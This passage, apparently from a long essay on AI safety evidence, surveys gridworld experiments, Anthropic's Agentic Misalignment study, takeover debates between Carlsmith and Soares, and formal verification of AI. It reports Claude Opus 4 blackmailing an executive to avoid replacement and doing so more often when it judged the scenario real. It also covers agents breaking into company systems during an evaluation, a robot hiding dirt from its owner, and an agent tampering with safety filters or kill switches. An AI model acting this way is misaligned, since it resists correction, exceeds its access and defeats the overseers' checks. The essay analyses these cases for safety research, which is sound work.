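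Both points apply to AI. Hard optimisation of a flawed proxy can leave people worse off than before in three models: Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of omitted features, Cross and colleagues' model of a proxy with a hidden spike, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model of errors that depend on the goal. These models differ enough that their agreement is some evidence for the result. But in the basic version of each, nobody intervenes while the agent is optimising, so the agreement is no evidence about how well people would correct it. The claim that most goals favour survival does worse on Levins's test, since Gallow and Tarsney reach different conclusions about it.

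Volterra could also compare his equations with fish catches, but nobody can check a model of extinction that way. Researchers can check some of its intermediate claims, but they need experiments to do so. One such claim is that agents disable restrictions when this helps them reach a goal.

### From gridworlds to simulated companies

In 2017 Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind published *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of eight small environments that each isolate one safety problem. The agent with the bucket over its head, from the opening section, comes from this set. In another environment, an agent that takes the shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner and cannot get it out again. The agent is rewarded for reaching the goal, while a separate score that it never sees also counts the damage. Two standard learning algorithms of the time failed to solve the environments satisfactorily.

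These experiments made the causes of failure clear because the board was small enough for the researchers to work out the best behaviour. However, the researchers had placed each hazard there themselves, and an agent that can only move up, down, left and right has few ways to behave unexpectedly.

Recent evaluations give language models tools, documents and long tasks. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study by Anthropic, tested models that handled a fictional company's email. Each model read that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96 per cent of runs. The researchers designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid replacement, so this figure does not estimate how often models blackmail people in ordinary use.

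A simulation like this avoids the problem with the chalk circle because it combines a doubtful goal with apparent reach, but the people at risk are imaginary. Researchers don't have to solve the environment, and the model may find strategies they hadn't listed. The main difficulty is that a model may behave differently when it believes the situation is real. In a further version, Claude Opus 4 had to state whether it was in a test. It resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in under 7 per cent of those in which it said it was in a test. These statements may not have accurately reflected what it had inferred, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on reassuring results from obvious tests.

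Rare failures are hard to rule out by testing, even if the tests are perfectly realistic. If 1,000 independent runs produce no harmful act, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a system run a million times a day would do harm about 3,000 times a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure, and all of them would have to resemble real use.

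Incidents outside the laboratory avoid some of these problems because nobody designed them to provoke a failure. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face. The incident, which METR investigated, shows that agents can act in ways their designers did not foresee.

### Would smaller disasters come first?

A single well-documented failure can prove that something is possible, and repeated failures can show what makes it more common. Neither shows that harm would keep growing until it reached everyone. Carlsmith's estimates suggest how uncertain existential catastrophe would remain even after a severe failure. If AI systems had already sought power and caused a trillion dollars of damage, his first four premises would be settled, and his figures for the last two would put the probability of existential catastrophe at 38 per cent,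 up from 5.

He hesitates over the fifth premise because people react to disasters. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build fewer reactors, and serious AI failures might lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements. Such reactions also make early failures harder to interpret, because they change the conditions under which later systems operate. A string of contained incidents might mean that society is learning to control AI, or that the systems have not yet been capable of doing more damage.

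A long record without incidents is ambiguous too. Carlsmith points out that a misaligned system with long-term goals may behave well for years after its release, until seeking power is worth the risk of being caught. Until then, its record would be the same as a safe system's. A record without incidents is better evidence of safety for systems that cannot plan so far ahead.

Soares doubts that there will be many large but survivable disasters to learn from. He thinks few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, since small improvements in reasoning can bring sudden gains in what a system can do. Carlsmith has some sympathy with this and has considered raising his estimate for the fifth premise. The two positions lead to different predictions, so a trillion-dollar failure that people contained would be evidence against Soares's position, even though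 it would also confirm that misaligned AI can do enormous damage.

Soares and Carlsmith also disagree about what people would do next. Soares points to the coronavirus pandemic, which he estimates cost about $10 trillion. He predicted that governments would not even ban the research that makes viruses more dangerous. The benefits of that research are doubtful and only a handful of academics defend it, while AI has much richer defenders. Carlsmith finds the comparison fairly compelling but contrasts it with the reaction to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were far smaller disasters. If a rogue AI system killed 50 million people before anyone could stop it, he would expect bans on research and threats of war against countries that continued. Soares agrees that such an event might change people's minds, but he thinks a system able to kill 50 million people would be unlikely to stop there.

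## What does this mean for proving AI systems safe?

While studying a proposal for aligning AI, Kovarik began to suspect that informative models must be complex. He wanted a model simple enough that he could prove what the proposed algorithm would do. In the models he could analyse, the algorithm worked, but so did reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is easier to implement. Those models were too simple to contain the problem that the algorithm was meant to solve. When he imagined richer models that did contain it, he could no longer analyse the algorithm and could only argue informally that the goal would have loopholes. He did find simple models where the algorithm worked and learning from human feedback failed, but to get them he had to give up on representing reality faithfully.

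A small example shows why this makes it hard to compare alignment methods by proof. Suppose a cleaning robot can wait, clean a room or sweep the dirt under the rug, and its owner values these outcomes at 0, 6 and −2. If she sees everything, her ratings are correct, and a robot trained on them will clean. A robot trained by any more elaborate method will also clean, so the model gives no reason to prefer one method. To tell the methods apart, the modeller has to add something the owner misses. Suppose she never looks under the rug, and rates a room with hidden dirt at 7 because the robot finished sooner. A robot trained on her ratings now hides the dirt. A rival method adds a second AI system that inspects the room and tells her about hidden dirt with probability q. Hiding dirt then earns an average rating of 7(1 − q) − 2q, which is less than the 6 for cleaning if q is above 1/9.

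This proves that the second method works if the inspector reports more than about 11 per cent of hidden dirt. But disagreements about such methods are mostly about whether a capable inspector would report honestly, and here the modeller just picks q. A model that derived q would need to include the inspector's training, its goals and what it could gain by keeping quiet.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

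Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want developers to prove that a powerful system is safe, or at least to prove an upper limit on the probability that it does harm. They argue that tests alone cannot justify enough confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, for example, and users found ways round its safety measures within a day of its release. Their approach has three parts:

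- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or limits the probability that it does not

If the verifier can establish that an AI system's outputs are safe, nobody has to understand how the system works inside. The verifier is also the easiest part to automate. Finding a proof can take enormous effort, but a few hundred lines of human-written code can check one, so people could let an untrusted AI system search for the proof.

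The complexity that Kovarik and colleagues found also affects the other two parts. The world model has to cover every future effect relevant to the specification. For a general-purpose assistant, these effects include whatever people do with its answers. Kovarik and colleagues list ways around restrictions, such as acting through other people. If the world model omits one of them, the verifier may still find a valid proof, and the system may still cause harm that way.

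The specification has to express harm in a formal language. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that any proxy for harm would be subject to Goodhart's law. Learning the specification from data is also difficult, because most sources of data fit many different reward functions, no matter how much data developers collect. One intermediate option Dalrymple and colleagues describe is a specification written in logic that relies on neural networks to recognise things such as people. A proof that a robot never moves near a person would then show only that it never moves near anything the network labels as a person.

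### Cautious models

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply first that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, then a system that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in a thousand, this lower bound is 99 per cent for 10 steps but only 37 per cent for 1,000. Developers could therefore run a system for a short time and verify it again before it continues. However, ε has to hold for the situations the system brings about, and a strong optimiser may seek out those where the model is wrong, as with the hidden spike in a proxy.

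A model can also allow for everything people might do, instead of predicting what they will do. Suppose a warehouse robot moves at 1 metre per second and takes at most half a second to notice a person and stop. The model's only assumption about people is that nobody walks faster than 2 metres per second. The robot and a person can then close a gap of at most 1.5 metres in that half second. A robot that begins to stop whenever someone comes within 1.5 metres will therefore never hit anyone while it is moving.

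With such caution, the robot would hardly move in a crowded warehouse. The approach also works much better for collisions than for advice. If the model allows a chatbot's users to do anything at all with an answer, no answer would count as safe, because some user could do harm after reading even a cake recipe.

They also reply that many scenarios of lost control assume an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if such a system is possible, so is a sufficiently accurate world model. This doesn't quite follow, because the system's model might be one that no person could audit. The system's plan can also succeed if its model is accurate only along the path it chooses, while a proof of safety has to cover every path it might take. Their last reply, which is stronger, is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes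 them explicit, so that regulators and the public can challenge them.

### What a proof leaves out

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson doubts that this programme will produce strong guarantees against major threats in the near term. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used PropCheck to prove that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs. The proof did not cover the landing itself, or even a faulty transistor in the computer. According to figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50 to about 40 per cent.

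Most of the threats that worry people involve human bodies and minds, which are far harder to model than a spacecraft. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. An exact simulation would also need exact starting measurements. Scientists at Google needed 1.4 petabytes of data to map a millionth of a human brain, so a whole brain at the same level of detail would take 1.4 million petabytes.

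Dickson's final objection is that it can be hard or impossible for users to confirm that a safety proof describes the machine they are using. Suppose someone buys a DNA synthesiser that comes with a proof that it cannot make anything harmful. She can check the proof's logic, but she would have to take the machine apart to find out whether its circuits match those in the proof. If she uses a chatbot on a distant server, she cannot check whether the proof matches the machine at all.

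One commenter on the post objected that Dickson had criticised a much more ambitious plan than the one described by Dalrymple and colleagues, who suggest starting with narrow tasks. Their examples include a synthesiser that provably won't make certain pathogens, and chips that provably stop working outside a permitted area. A synthesiser can compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences without simulating a human body, but the proof would not cover a new pathogen that isn't on the list. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a more ambitious system, with a world model that relates molecular structure to disease, and Dickson's objection does apply to that. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares what such proposals require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

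Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied in a comment on Dickson's post that engineers can design new systems that are easy to verify, so they do not have to verify existing ones. His main aim is to protect infrastructure from AI attacks, for example with software that has no security holes and hardware that limits how much computing an AI system can use.

Another participant accepted that people can prove a program will never run two motors in opposite directions, but said the program might still send a series of ordinary requests that triggers an unknown bug in a database on somebody else's server. To rule that out, the specification would have to describe every way the rest of the world can break. A third participant pointed out that a misaligned system might build its own infrastructure somewhere hidden, and Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem. Narrow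 proofs are worth having, but they protect particular targets and do not establish that the AI system itself is safe.

Omohundro also cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at a PhD level by 2026. Dickson agrees that AI is likely to help with proofs, but sees much less evidence that it will help with world models and specifications.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Other critics argue that nobody could prove alignment even with a perfect specification. They usually rely on a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. Rice considered properties of a program's behavior, rather than its code, that some programs have and others lack. He proved that for any such property, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether the program has it.

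Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply the theorem to AI in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They assume that people have already written a judge, a function that takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. Even with this function, no algorithm can determine for every AI program whether the judge would accept all its outputs.

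The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If one could, somebody could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts. Suppose a verifier could always determine whether a program ever produces a forbidden output. For any program A, we could write a second program, B, that runs A with A's output suppressed and produces the forbidden output if A stops. B is safe exactly when A runs forever. Checking B with the verifier would therefore show whether A stops, which contradicts Turing's result.

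The theorem rules out a verifier that is right about every program, but not one that sometimes answers "don't know" and is right whenever it gives a verdict. It also doesn't make any single program's safety undecidable. A given program is either safe or unsafe, so either an algorithm that always answers "safe" or one that always answers "unsafe" is right about it, although people may not know which.

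If the standard axioms of mathematics are consistent, some individual programs are safe but cannot be proved safe from those axioms. One example is a program that searches for a contradiction in the axioms and does harm only if it finds one. Proving it safe would require proving that the axioms are consistent, and Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that this cannot be proved from the axioms themselves. Engineers have no reason to build such a program, and they can choose designs that are easier to verify.

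Melo and colleagues give a simple design and a proof that it works. A filter shows each of the model's outputs to the judge, passes it on if the judge accepts it, and otherwise replaces it with a harmless answer that the judge is known to accept. Every output of the combined system is therefore acceptable to the judge. The proof assumes nothing about the model except that it always finishes its calculation, as an ordinary neural network does. The judge must always finish too. Without a filter, developers could in principle test every possible input, but there are more than 10^96 possible messages of just 40 characters, at 8 bits each.

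All the difficulty then lies in building the judge, which would need much the same world model and specification as before to recognise harmful advice. Melo and colleagues leave that problem aside, and they stress that always stopping does not make a system aligned.

Their guarantee can also fail when an agent runs a model repeatedly. The agent may never stop, and because the judge has approved each output only on its own, a series of acceptable requests could still crash the database. Melo and colleagues suggest forcing the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps, or including in its goal a penalty that grows with time until it outweighs any reward. Only the step limit guarantees that the agent stops, because the penalty relies on the agent maximising the goal that its designers wrote down.

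### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that a system that always stops can be checked only in its current form. He represents self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor, and argues that no algorithm can tell, for every currently safe program, whether its successor will also be safe. He concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing, which he regards as narrow AI.

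The theorem again concerns arbitrary programs, so the conclusion is too strong. Suppose a model rewrites itself every night, but its outputs pass through a fixed filter and each answer has a time limit. The model's behaviour could keep changing for years, and the judge would still accept every output, because the proof does not depend on the model. Developers could also require a proof of safety before each change, though they would then reject some safe changes that are hard to verify.

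Gumbau Mezquita would count both arrangements as a loss of generality, since the system can no longer make arbitrary changes to itself. They do lose generality, but much less than if the system stopped changing altogether. The more serious problem in practice is that the filter runs on a computer that a capable agent might tamper with, and the proof assumes that the agent cannot.

### How much communication does agreement take?

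Even where a proof is possible in principle, people may have to communicate a great deal before a system knows what they want. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) studies how much communication is needed to reach agreement in a model with N agents, some of them human, and M tasks. Each task has at most D possible states, and a function f gives every state a value between 0 and 1. The agents have different information and may start with different beliefs. They agree on a task once, with probability above 1 − δ, their expectations of f differ by at most ε. They are perfectly rational, want to cooperate and have unlimited computing power, and each knows which states the others can initially tell apart.

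Nayebi's lower bound on the number of bits they must exchange is

Ω(M N² log(1/ε))

The symbol Ω means that the number grows at least as fast as the expression after it, apart from a constant factor. The bound is for the worst case, so some tasks require this much communication, but not necessarily all.

In the proof, each agent knows one random number, and f depends on the sum of these numbers. If one agent sends another t bits about its number, Nayebi calculates that the probability of agreement is at most 2ε × 2^t. To reach agreement with probability at least 1 − δ, t must be at least log₂((1 − δ)/2ε). With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 6 bits. For a million such tasks, the bound is 6 million bits, which is less than a megabyte. The bound becomes prohibitive only if the number of tasks or agents is astronomically large.

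The factor N² is also doubtful. Nayebi adds up the bits that every pair of agents needs, but one message can serve many pairs. In the example from the proof, all the agents could send their numbers to a coordinator, who adds them up and sends everyone the total. For 100 agents with ε = 0.01, adding up the pairs gives about 30,000 bits, while using a coordinator takes only about 2,800. The number of bits needed with a coordinator grows only slightly faster than N, so with enough agents it falls below any fixed multiple of N².

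Nayebi also proves an upper bound, which for one task and two agents is on the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages. If 100 yes-or-no facts describe a task, D is about 10^30, and Nayebi concludes that agreement is impractical for tasks of that size. But the upper bound applies to one particular method, and the lower bound, which does not depend on D, does not rule out a faster one. If the agents start with the same beliefs, an earlier result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson removes D from the upper bound as well.

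Marklund and colleagues' minimum for a safe proxy can be far larger, because their designer has to convey everything before anyone knows which outcomes will be attainable. Neither result shows that an agent that knows what people want will act on it.

### From proofs to safety cases

The theorems of Rice and Nayebi are about models, and they apply to anything that satisfies their assumptions. The proof for the Mars lander was about one particular piece of software. A safety case is broader than either, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with proofs, tests and inspections each supporting a part of it. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of powerful AI systems to be required to make such a case, with figures for the remaining risk.

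The table sketches a safety case for the warehouse robot. The figures are invented, and each is an upper limit on how often a claim fails.

| Claim | Support | Failures per million encounters |
|---|---|---|
| If the claims below hold, the moving robot hits nobody | Proof | 0 |
| The sensors detect anyone within 1.5 metres | Tests | 10 |
| The robot stops within half a second | Tests | 5 |
| Nobody walks faster than 2 metres per second | Measurements | 20 |
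| The robot runs the software that the proof describes | Inspection | 1 |

The robot can hit someone only if at least one of these claims fails, so the risk is at most the sum of their probabilities of failure, which is 36 in a million. This limit holds even if the failures are related.

The proof supplies the most certain line of the table, and all the remaining risk comes from the other lines. Developers would reduce that risk by improving the sensors or slowing the robot down, not by proving more theorems. Bridge engineering has combined theory with evidence in a similar way. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent a decade. Dickson would add that engineers achieved this by estimating how structures behave, without guarantees.

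A safety case for a capable AI agent is harder to make, because the agent may affect the evidence. Tests of a robot's brakes are informative because the robot isn't trying to defeat the tests. An agent may behave differently in tests, as Claude Opus 4 seemed to, so the case would also need to show that it behaves the same way in use. Nobody yet knows how to show this for a system that plans far ahead.

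### What can be proved today

In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a successful proof. An automated tool analysed a neural network that had learned to add numbers and wrote out the network's method as a short Python program. Tegmark's team then used Dafny, a language for verifying software, to prove that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those not in the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example, but the experiments on goal misgeneralisation could not provide such a guarantee about situations unlike training.

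It works because addition has an exact definition and the answer depends only on the numbers being added. The proof covers the extracted program, not the network. The network might still give a different answer on some input, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to run the program instead.

Developers can prove similar claims about other software with an exact specification, such as a filter that blocks listed outputs or a counter that stops an agent after a thousand steps. They can also prove that a switch cuts the power to a computer if the hardware works as described. They cannot prove that the system running on that computer will never persuade anyone to leave the switch alone, because that would require a model of the people it talks to. They also cannot prove that a large language model's advice will never hurt anyone. They cannot prove that the model's goals match their own either,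 because they do not yet have an exact statement of what they would be proving.
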